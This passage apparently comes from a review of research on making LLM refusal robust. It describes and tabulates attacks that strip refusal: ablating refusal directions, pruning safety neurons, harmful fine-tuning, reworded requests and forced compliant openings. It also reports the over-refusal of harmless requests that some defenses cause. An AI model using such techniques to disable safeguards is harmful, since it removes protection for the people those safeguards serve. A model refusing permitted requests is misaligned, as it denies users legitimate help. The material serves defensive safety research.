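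Refusal might instead fail because the model suddenly learns a different way of responding. The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as giving poor medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other situations. Springer and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which models remained stable for several training steps and then failed quickly. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behavior changed well after the overall size of the gradient (the gradient norm) peaked.

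The delay could reflect a transition inside the model that takes time to show in its replies, or a smooth loss of margin, since replies change only when the margin runs out. Measuring the margin at every step could separate these explanations. Under the fourth-power law, doubling the number of steps would multiply the lost margin by 16, while a transition would produce a break in the margin. Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal after harmless training, so a transition in one does not imply a transition in the other.

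In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reports sharp transitions in preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. He trained three models, each with about seven billion weights, at 13 settings of β, which controls the strength of this training. Pollanen treats a higher β as more pressure to change, but β usually stands for the strength of the pull towards the starting model. Mistral-7B's average score on three logic questions was above zero only at three settings close together, while Qwen-1.5-7B's score changed smoothly.

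Much of the jump in Mistral could be noise. The three positive scores were between 0.04 and 0.16. At a nearby setting, five runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13.

### Whether lost refusal comes back

If refusal has hysteresis, it depends on the model's history as well as on current conditions, so undoing the cause of the damage will not restore it. Pollanen tested for this in Mistral-7B. He trained one set of models for 200 steps at a β of 0.01, and another for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the first set averaged 0.29 on the logic questions and the second averaged −0.12.

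The second set also had twice as much training, which could explain the difference without any hysteresis. Training a third set at 0.01 for all 400 steps would have settled this. The test measured logic, formatting and other abilities, but not refusal.

The available evidence suggests that refusal is easy to recover. Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to zero with ten safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after training on 5,000. They also restored much of the refusal without changing any weights, by starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The result agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that the opening words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses.

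A repaired model with an ASR of zero may still have smaller margins than the original model, so it might lose refusal more quickly the next time someone fine-tunes it. A single test of refusal cannot detect this form of hysteresis, but repeating the same harmless training on the repaired model would reveal it.

### Early-warning signals

The margin is the most direct warning signal. If the fourth-power law holds and the model stops refusing a request at step 100, the margin for that request has fallen by 10% at step 56 and by 41% at step 80, though the model still refuses at both points. An operator who checked the margin often enough would have time to stop training. In the harshest experiments with harmless data, the whole collapse took at most 25 steps, so an operator who checked every 100 steps would miss it.

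The gradient sizes that Bach and colleagues used are a less direct signal, but they are available before training starts, so an operator could remove risky examples in advance. Doing so can reduce performance on the new task, at least under the strictest filtering. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusal better than training on examples near the median, but lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

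The overlap score can be computed only from the finished weight change, so it can help assess a model before release but cannot predict the damage before training. The gradient norm peaks before the behavior changes, so the peak might give some warning, but it could also reflect ordinary learning of the new task. Pollanen proposes monitoring how unevenly training proceeds from step to step. In Mistral-7B, this unevenness fell by 37% between two neighboring settings of β, close to the supposed transition. The two settings were compared across separate training runs, so the drop does not show that the signal would give a warning within one run.

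### Why freezing the safety weights is not enough

Wei and colleagues found that models could still lose refusal through fine-tuning when their safety-critical weights were largely frozen. Freezing these weights seems a natural safeguard if refusal depends on a small part of the model.

One reason, according to the theory of Springer and colleagues, is that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, so directions identified at the start become outdated. A defense that blocks movement along the sensitive directions would have to update them repeatedly during training. This argument is theoretical, and their experiments did not test such a defense.

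Fine-tuning may also strengthen the compliance signal without weakening the refusal signal. Guo and colleagues estimated the scores for refusing and complying words at each layer of Llama, just before the first word of the reply. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. For example, if a request has a refusal score of 10 and fine-tuning raises its compliance score from 6 to 12, the margin falls from 4 to −2 while the refusal score stays at 10. Freezing the weights that produce the refusal score would not prevent this.

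Guo and colleagues locate the change in the last layer because copying that layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the margin. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the conversion into word scores comes after the last layer. Copying its activations would therefore restore nearly the whole margin wherever in the model the change had started.

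Refusal may not depend on a separate part of the model. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for a safety subspace, a set of directions that affects safety but not other abilities. They tested the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights. Updates along these directions had unusually strong effects, but they strengthened both useful and harmful behavior.

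They then fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and tried to filter out the harm by removing directions from the weight change. The table shows how much of each effect remained when they kept half of the directions.

| Model | Gain in mathematics kept | Increase in harmfulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 45% |

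The filter removed more than half of the added harmfulness in each model, but in the two larger models it removed an even larger share of the benefit. Useful and harmful training also changed the weights in similar directions. The changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from useful training than with those from safety training, although a shared safety subspace should have produced the opposite result.

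Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate subspace in the activations either. This is compatible with the work on refusal directions, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions along which activations vary most, and refusal may account for only a small part of that variation. Their weight results are also consistent with the pruning experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which refusal and general ability overlapped.

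Constraints on the direction of training can still help. *AsFT* penalizes any movement during fine-tuning away from the line between the model's versions with and without safety training. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using data with up to 20% harmful examples, the average share of harmful replies fell from 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.1%, and accuracy on the new task stayed at about 83%. Nearly all possible updates point away from any single line, so the penalty may work partly by keeping the total change small. In that case, it could succeed even if refusal did not occupy a subspace of its own.

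## Training models to refuse with components removed

Several newer methods disable the parts of a model that refusal depends on most and train the model to refuse without them. Coalson and Hong found that removing a single refusal direction makes ordinary models comply, and they designed the most direct test of whether training can create functional redundancy.

### Blocking one direction after another

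The training runs for ten rounds. At the start of each round, Coalson and Hong search the current model for a refusal direction, using Wollschläger and colleagues' method. They then block this direction, and those from all earlier rounds, in every layer and at every word:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is the list of activations for one word, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the blocked directions. For example, blocking the first two coordinates of (3, 4, 12) leaves (0, 0, 12).

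With these directions blocked, the model trains on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Strengthening a blocked direction would not reduce its error, so it has to learn to refuse some other way. It also trains on 4,700 harmless requests with nothing blocked, and a penalty keeps its next-token probabilities close to the original model's. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma-2-2B without this penalty, it answered only 41% of harmless requests.

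Each round produces a new version of the model, and the researchers keep the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on 50 separate harmful requests.

### The control on Llama-3-8B

For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained a second Llama-3-8B in the same way, except that each round blocked only the newest direction, so the model could still use directions from earlier rounds. They then tested each model with its own ten directions. They added each direction to harmless requests to see whether it triggered refusal, and removed the directions cumulatively while the model responded to 200 harmful requests.

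| Test | All earlier directions blocked in training | Only the newest blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that cut answers to harmless requests below 80% | 5 | 5 |
| Directions that cut them below 10% | 3 | 1 |
| ASR with no directions removed | 0% | 0% |
| ASR with all ten removed | 1% | 97% |

Both models had several directions that could trigger refusal, but only the first could refuse without them. The two models had the same amount of training on the same requests, so extra safety training alone does not explain the difference.

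The control model's ASR rose steadily as Coalson and Hong removed more directions, so the less redundant model degraded gracefully. The redundant model's damage curve stayed flat through ten directions, where the test stopped. The model may continue to hold beyond that or collapse at the eleventh.

The 1% result mainly shows that the training worked on new requests, because the model had already been trained to refuse with most or all of these directions blocked. Searching the finished model for a new refusal direction is a fairer test. Removing a direction found with the 2024 method gave an ASR of 0%, compared with 92% in the original Llama-3-8B. Removing one found with Wollschläger and colleagues' method gave 17%, compared with 93% in the original. This is a large improvement, though each test removed only one direction.

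### Reworded requests

Coalson and Hong mainly evaluated their models with six methods that reword harmful requests or add text to them. In ordinary models, these methods reduced activation along the refusal direction by up to 83%, so they are relevant here even though they do not damage the model. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, fail-closed training reduced the average attack success rate from 28% to 1.6%.

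The closest competing method was latent adversarial training, with an average ASR of 2.1%. It changes a model's activations in the way that best elicits harmful replies and trains the model to resist those changes. The difference between the two methods was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models.

The table compares these methods with two others. DeepRefusal, from 2025, removes a single refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and words during training. Embedding-level adversarial training makes harmful changes to the numbers that represent the words of a request, without removing anything. The removal column shows averages over four models and both ways of finding a direction.

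| Training | ASR, reworded requests | ASR, one refusal direction removed | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% |
| Latent adversarial | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% |
| Embedding-level adversarial | 4.5% | 5.4% | 46.4% |

Fail-closed and latent adversarial training perform almost equally on reworded requests but very differently when a direction is removed, so resistance to rewording is poor evidence of redundancy. An experiment on Gemma-2-2B also supports this conclusion. On reworded requests, the version that blocked only the newest direction had an attack success rate about five times that of the full method, but still far below the original model's 55%.

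Models can also learn to withstand the removal of components without being trained with them removed. Embedding-level adversarial training did better than DeepRefusal in this test, although it never removed a direction. But it also made models refuse more than half of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Fail-closed training had milder side effects, but it still made some models refuse more harmless requests. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average. Half of that average comes from ordinary instructions, which nearly every model answers. The other half comes from harmless requests that sound dangerous, where Llama-2-7B dropped from 72% to 46% and Gemma-2-9B from 100% to 76%. There were only 50 of these requests, so each one counts for two percentage points. General ability hardly changed, with average accuracy falling from 63.4% to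 62.9% and a conversation score from 6.6 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Silencing neurons during fine-tuning

Other researchers have tried to build redundancy at the level of neurons. SafeNeuron, from early 2026, identifies safety-critical neurons once and freezes them during preference training, so that training has to strengthen refusal elsewhere. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, object that the set of safety-critical neurons goes out of date as training changes the model, so their method updates it every 200 training steps.

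NeuronGuard runs while a developer fine-tunes a model for some ordinary task. In each layer, a simple classifier learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the method selects the 5% of neurons that count most towards a verdict of "harmful". The safety part of the training then minimizes the sum of three terms:

L_safe = L_ref + L_abl + L_cons

The first term, L_ref, is the model's error in producing a standard refusal to a harmful request when all its neurons are working. L_abl is the same error with the selected neurons set to zero. L_cons measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ between these two conditions, so it penalizes any dependence on the selected neurons.

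The developer's task adds its own error term. If the task and safety terms would move the weights in conflicting directions, the method picks one of the two updates at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other.

Gao and colleagues then removed safety-critical neurons from the finished models, using a method from another group. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

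| Model | No defense | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

On reworded requests, NeuronGuard's ASR was at most 1% in these models. Accuracy on the sentiment task was one to three percentage points lower than with no defense. Accuracy on mathematics problems was two or three points lower in Llama and Falcon, and seven points lower in Qwen.

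The explanation for this success is less convincing than the results. According to Gao and colleagues, silencing the most important neurons forces others to take over. They tested this explanation on Llama by leaving out parts of the method.

| Version | ASR after neuron removal | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L_ref only | 71% | 92% |
| L_ref and L_abl | 78% | 89% |
| All three terms, conflicts not resolved | 80% | 59% |
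| Full method, list of neurons fixed | 29% | 92% |
| Full method | 4% | 92% |

Training the model to refuse with neurons silenced did not help by itself, since adding L_abl to L_ref slightly raised ASR. It helped only when the method also included the consistency term and resolved conflicts between updates. The version that left conflicts unresolved scored barely above chance on a task with two possible answers, so its training had probably gone wrong more generally.

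The evidence for updating the list is stronger. After neuron removal, the attack success rate was 26% when the method updated the list every 800 steps, 10% with updates every 400 steps, 4% with updates every 200 and 1% with updates every 50. Updating every 50 steps also lowered task accuracy to 88% and took about three times as long as the default.

Gao and colleagues checked accuracy on the developer's task but not whether the models still answered other harmless requests. A model could learn to classify reviews, refuse almost everything else and still score very well on both of their measures. This matters because over-refusal was the main drawback of the comparable methods that Coalson and Hong tested.

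The paper also proves that the method lowers an upper limit on ASR, but the proof does not describe the finished model. It assumes that an attack succeeds if it exploits at least one of s available safety-critical neurons, each independently with probability α. The risk is then

1 − (1 − α)^s

If α is 0.01, the risk is 63% with 100 neurons and 18% with 20. According to the proof, NeuronGuard achieves such a reduction because silenced neurons can no longer be exploited, but the finished model runs with all its neurons switched on. The formula also implies that spreading refusal over 200 neurons would raise the risk to 87%, because it describes a system in which every part has to work rather than a redundant one.

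### Removing neurons gradually

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) remove a fixed list of neurons in stages. They first rank the model's safety-critical neurons with an existing method and freeze their weights. They then remove the most important neurons and train the model to prefer safe replies over harmful ones. At regular intervals during training, they remove the next group, until none of the listed neurons is left. They restore all the neurons when training ends.

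They remove the neurons gradually because a model that loses them all at once has little safe behavior left to build on and becomes weaker at ordinary tasks. They start with the most important neurons because if the least important went first, the model would still refuse and would have little to learn. The second reason also suggests a weakness in SafeNeuron, because the neurons it freezes keep working.

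The method uses only 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 harmless examples. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models by removing neurons or a refusal direction after training. They scored replies from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). The table gives average scores before and after the new training.

| Model | Neurons removed with the method used in training | Neurons removed with another method | Refusal direction removed |
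|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

These removals used a new search of each trained model, so they were not limited to the neurons on the original list. The training also reduced the average share of reworded requests that the models fulfilled, from between 42% and 69% to between 13% and 33%.

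The training seems to have only small downsides. Afterward, the models refused 1% to 4% of 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, compared with 2% to 5% before. On four of the five ability tests, no score fell by more than four points. Scores on the fifth, TruthfulQA, rose by 9 to 14 points.

To find out what produced the gain, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko varied the training of Gemma-2-2B.

| Training of Gemma-2-2B | Score after neuron removal |
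|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Preference training, nothing removed | 0.52 |
| Random neurons removed gradually | 0.50 |
| All safety-critical neurons removed at the start | 0.38 |
| All removed at the start, then gradually restored | 0.31 |
| Full method | 0.23 |

About two fifths of the improvement came from preference training alone. Removing random neurons during training added almost nothing, so the components removed have to be ones that refusal depends on. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary dropout, which removes neurons at random, would protect refusal against targeted removal.

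The benefit of removing neurons gradually is less certain. Training for longer with the full method raised the score from 0.23 to 0.32. The gap between the full method and gradual restoration is no larger than this increase, so it may depend on details of the training.

### Removing three times as many neurons

The tests with the original removal method took out 1% of the neurons in each of five rounds. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko extended this to 15 rounds, removing 15% of the neurons in total.

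| Model | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | Original model, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

None of the models collapsed suddenly in this range. The scores are pessimistic in one respect because they count only the most harmful reply to each request across rounds, so adding rounds can raise a score but not lower it. Llama-3-8B scored below 0.1 in each of the first five rounds, but 0.11 when the rounds were combined.

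However, a low score does not always mean a refusal, because a useless reply also scores 0. Removing 15% of the neurons may have left some models unable to write a useful harmful answer. The original models still wrote such answers after five rounds, so five rounds of removal do not necessarily ruin a model, but there is no comparable figure for them after 15 rounds.

### What still refuses after ten directions

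The strongest evidence for redundancy is still that Coalson and Hong's Llama-3-8B refused almost everything with ten directions removed. But only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful requests. Their average cosine similarity with the activations was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless requests. For directions six to ten, the similarity was close to zero.

Removing a direction has no effect if the activations have no component along it. The last five removals were therefore a much weaker test than the first five. The search would also count a direction as new even if it was tilted by only a thousandth of a degree from those it had already found.

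With all ten directions removed, the model must still have had some way to refuse that the search did not find. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model a nonlinear mechanism, which a search for single directions would miss. That mechanism could consist of many pathways or only one. The surviving refusals show that the known directions are not necessary for refusal, but they do not show how many alternatives remain.

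The five active directions also probably do not fail independently. One way of rewording requests reduced the activation along all five by 10% to 15%. Two others reduced it by 53% to 58% along the first two and by 25% to 45% along the other three. Coalson and Hong emphasize that no rewording suppressed every direction completely, but the directions weakened together, as they would under a common cause. Multiplying their separate chances of failure would therefore make the model look safer than it is.

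### Whether the protection carries over to other damage

Researchers often test these models with the same kind of damage they used in training. Gao and colleagues, for example, attacked NeuronGuard by repeatedly removing neurons that they identified with the same type of classifier used in its training. After five rounds, ASR was 9%, compared with 83% without a defense. When they chose the neurons with a more flexible, nonlinear classifier, ASR was 5%. The first test closely matches the training, and the second differs only in how it chooses the neurons.

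*Addition by Subtraction* offers better evidence of transfer, because training with neurons removed also protected models when they lost a refusal direction. But in Qwen3-4B, the protection was weaker against a different method of removing neurons, with a harmfulness score of 0.44 compared with 0.13 under the method used in training.

Testing a defense with only one method of removing neurons can make it look more robust than it is. Circuit breakers, an earlier defense, train a model to divert harmful internal states into useless output. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Llama-3-8B with this defense, it scored 0.16 under one removal method, which alone would have suggested it was robust, and 0.79 under the other.

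Training that protects a model against one attack can also leave it vulnerable to another. Llama-3-8B refused even with all ten directions removed, but its ASR was still 84% to 88% when Coalson and Hong forced its replies to begin with 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. With the same forced openings, fail-closed versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B had ASRs of at most 5.5%. Llama had apparently learned several ways to begin a refusal without learning to stop once it had started to comply.

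The three studies report no tests of how the finished models respond to rounding, random noise or further fine-tuning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove refusal. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because anyone who can remove neurons from a model can also fine-tune it.

Redundancy may not help against fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can strengthen the compliance signal without weakening the refusal signal, so a model could comply even with all its refusal pathways intact.

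NeuronGuard operates during fine-tuning, but only if the developer chooses to use it and controls the whole training process. It provides no evidence about what happens when a customer later fine-tunes the model without it.

### Redundancy or entanglement

Coalson and Hong also removed safety-critical weights from their fail-closed models, using the method of Wei and colleagues. Most of the ordinary models had largely stopped refusing after losing less than 8% of their accuracy, but the fail-closed models lost about 19% before the attack success rate (ASR) first passed 85%. Llama-3-8B was the most resistant, with an ASR of 78% after losing nearly 25% of its accuracy.

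They interpret the greater loss of ability as a sign of redundancy. If refusal has more pathways, researchers must remove more weights to disable it, which does more harm to the model's other abilities. But training might instead have made refusal and general ability depend on the same weights, in which case removing even a few of them would damage general ability.

Some invented numbers show why the published comparison cannot separate these explanations.

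| Model | Weights removed before refusal fails | Accuracy lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 5 points |
| Redundant | 6% | 15 points |
| Entangled | 2% | 15 points |

A graph of ASR against accuracy would show the same improvement for the redundant and the entangled model. The models differ in how much damage refusal survives. Coalson and Hong tried many combinations of thresholds and plotted the highest accuracy at each level of ASR, so their plot doesn't show how many weights were removed. Reporting ASR and accuracy at each share of weights removed would help distinguish the two models.

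The distinction between redundancy and entanglement matters more for accidental damage than for deliberate removal of refusal. Removing refusal makes both models much less capable, which limits the harm they can do. With accidental damage, the redundant model in this example would keep working after losing the 2% of weights that disables the entangled one. An operator who wants refusal to withstand a faulty component needs redundancy, since entanglement only makes it more likely that a model that loses refusal will also be less capable.

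The direction tests give clearer evidence of redundancy, because Llama-3-8B kept refusing after losing directions that could trigger refusal by themselves. The neuron studies are harder to interpret. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they do not measure how widely refusal is spread through the model. They call refusal "denser" only in the sense that it depends less on the neurons they originally identified.

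Training could reduce this dependence by moving refusal to other neurons without leaving a working copy in the original ones. The original neurons keep their old weights during training, but the layers around them change, so they may no longer produce refusals once they are restored. To check whether each set of neurons can produce refusals on its own, researchers would have to disable each set in turn while leaving the other intact, and measure refusal and ordinary ability each time.

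## Spreading refusal through training data and optimization

Training with components removed pushes a model to rely less on the parts it relies on most, but it does not explain why refusal came to depend on so few parts. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces this concentration to the wording of the refusals in the training data. Harmful requests cover many topics, but the refusals that developers pair with them often begin with the same word. If this is the cause, developers might spread refusal across more of the model just by varying the refusals in the training data.

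### Why identical openings concentrate refusal

To choose the next token, a model compares its last layer's activations with a list of numbers for each possible token, called the token's output vector. Training on a refusal that starts with "I" moves the activations towards the output vector for "I". The gradient for one example is

g = Wp − w

where w is the output vector of the target token and Wp is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. Training moves the activations along −g. If every refusal starts with "I", w is the same for a request about explosives and a request about fraud, so both examples push the activations in a similar direction. The term Wp can differ between requests, but the shared term remains in every push.

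Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank of a matrix that has one row per example:

stable rank = (Frobenius norm)² / (spectral norm)²

Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and the squared spectral norm is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. Ten rows of length 1 that all point the same way have a stable rank of 10/10 = 1. If five rows point one way and the other five all point in a single direction at right angles to the first, it is 10/5 = 2. The value can be low even when the rows differ. If each of the ten rows combines a shared part of length 1 with an individual part of length 0.5, at right angles to everything else, the stable rank is about 1.2.

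For the first tokens of the refusals, the formula becomes very simple. Each row has a 1 in the column of its target token and zeros elsewhere, so N examples give a sum of N, and the most common token accounts for as much of it as there are examples that use it. Therefore

stable rank of first-token targets = 1 / (frequency of the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. Adding a few rare openings raises it only slightly. With one opening at 70% and three at 10% each, it is 1.43. Qi and colleagues found that at least 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies began with "I". A set of training refusals with that mix of openings would have a stable rank of at most 1.04.

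### The evidence from a small model

Labunets tested this explanation on versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion weights, that its developer had published from several stages of training. The version without safety training had no direction whose removal affected refusal. Such a direction appeared after the first stage of training on example replies, and removing it had a larger effect in later versions. The stages differ in both data and method, so this comparison cannot show which change mattered.

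Labunets then compared two sets of activation changes in the model. The first was the differences between harmful requests and the average harmless one in the finished model, and the second was the shifts caused by one small training step towards a refusal. Both sets had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, although 60 examples would have allowed values up to 60. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards other replies moved them the opposite way. The two sets matched only partially. In the middle layer where removing the refusal direction works well, the overlap between their other main directions depended more on the set of requests than on whether the target was a refusal.

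In the most direct test, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings for the refusals. The resulting models were compared at the point in training when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less. Among models tracked throughout training, the largest such drop was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with 16.

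With 40 questions, those losses correspond to 22 and 15 refusals. A difference of seven could easily be chance, though the trend across the five models gives it some support. In both versions followed throughout training, the loss peaked early and then shrank, so the amount of training matters as well as the wording. Labunets also used the same questions to find each direction and to test its removal, so removal might be less effective on new questions.

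Results from a model this small may also not hold for larger ones. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but was not enough in those with eight billion or more parameters.

### Why a higher stable rank is not redundancy

Each row of the matrix represents a different request, so a high stable rank may only mean that different requests rely on different directions. If four equal groups of requests each depend on a different direction, the stable rank is 4, and removing the directions one at a time reduces the refusal rate from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and finally 0%. Refusal degrades gracefully in this case even though no request has a backup direction. If any of the four directions could produce refusal for every request, the refusal rate would stay at 100% until the last direction was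 removed.

Labunets removed only one direction from each model, so the results cannot distinguish these cases. A low stable rank does not rule out redundancy among neurons. If four neurons could each trigger refusal and always switched on together in the same proportions, the stable rank would be 1, even though the model could lose any three of them and still refuse. Labunets says varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defense by themselves.

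### What varied wording does in larger models

Varied openings have another benefit, which Kim and Kim (2026) tested in larger models in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained four models with seven to nine billion weights on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They separated each refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that followed it. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless requests that sound dangerous from XSTest.

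| Form of the training refusals | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 2% | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% | 44% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then reason | 2% | 55% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |

When every safety example opened with the same friendly phrase, the model refused many harmless requests even though the phrase contained no refusal, so the repetition itself seems to cause some of the unnecessary refusals. Training on the stock statement also made the model more certain of its first token, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded dangerous. On a second harmful benchmark, the model trained on reasons alone answered 6% of requests, compared with 2% for the models trained with stock or varied statements, so removing the statement altogether may make the model slightly less safe.

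Kim and Kim's results suggest that a developer could vary the openings of refusals without the over-refusal that often came with training under removal. But Kim and Kim did not damage any of these models, so their results are not evidence that varied refusals survive damage better.

### Explaining refusals at length

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole reply rather than just the opening. They used GPT-4o to write refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refuses and explains the ethical reasons. They trained three models on these refusals mixed with 5,711 ordinary examples. They then removed a refusal direction from each model, choosing the one whose removal lowered refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent.

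| Model | Refusal before and after removal | Coherent replies after removal | MMLU before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 100% → 20.7% | 100% | 47.5% → 46.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusals | 100% → 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% | 65.6% → 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100% → 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
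| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% | 60.9% → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100% → 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary models but by at most 9.1 points in the trained ones, which stayed above 90%. The training itself lowered MMLU exam scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. In two of the trained models, removing the direction harmed general ability more than it did in their ordinary versions, which suggests that refusal is partly entangled with other abilities. But the trained Qwen2.5-3B lost only half a point on MMLU and still refused 90.9% of requests, so entanglement cannot explain the whole result.

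Incoherent replies do not explain it either. Even if the judge had counted every incoherent reply from the damaged Llama as a refusal, the model would still have coherently refused about 82% of the requests, assuming the incoherent replies came from the same test.

A more serious problem is that the judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a damaged model that wrote the neutral overview and then stopped, without refusing, would probably count as having refused. The study also lacks a comparison model trained on the same requests with ordinary short refusals, so the length of the refusals may not be what helped.

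Extra safety training alone can make a large difference, at least against neuron removal. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for a method that trains with refusal neurons masked. The extra training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after neuron removal from 56% to 7% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 89% to 78% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that training on extended refusals spreads the safety signal over many dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing the refusal direction shrank this distance by 38% in the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13% in the version trained on extended refusals. But after removal, the ordinary Llama refused far less often than the trained Llama, even though its distance was larger (83 compared with 61). The distance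 is therefore a poor explanation of which model keeps refusing, although distances in two differently trained models may not be comparable.

### Training on slightly damaged copies

Developers can also leave the examples alone and change how they update the weights. Ordinary training computes the gradient at the model's current weights. Zeroth-order optimization instead estimates it by testing perturbed copies of the model:

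g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β)

Here θ stands for the weights, v is a list of random numbers with one entry per weight, β sets the size of the perturbation, and f is the error on the training examples. Suppose β is 1 and the error is 0 at the current weights, 0 in one perturbed copy and 2 in the opposite one. The ordinary gradient may be zero, in which case ordinary training would stop there. The zeroth-order estimate is (2 − 0)/2 = 1 times v, so the update moves the model away from the copy with the higher error. Over many random perturbations, the method lowers the average error in the region around the current weights, not just the error at those weights.

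Liu and colleagues define a model's robustness gap as its average error after random weight changes minus its error without them. They prove that one small enough zeroth-order step from a point where the ordinary gradient is zero reduces this gap on average. The proof assumes a smooth error function and does not estimate how many refusals the step would preserve.

In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then ten zeroth-order optimization steps. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), measured with Llama Guard 3.

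| Damage | Original model | After 100 ordinary steps | After ten more zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0% | 25.0% | 19.7% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 22.3% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, level 0.10 | 37.3% | 26.0% | 25.1% |
| Activation noise, level 0.12 | 62.7% | 59.2% | 56.7% |

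Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement in nearly every case. The zeroth-order steps brought small further gains. Longer training alone does not explain these gains, because 110 ordinary steps gave a higher average ASR under every kind of damage tested. The added stage took about 13% more time and used a third of the peak memory.

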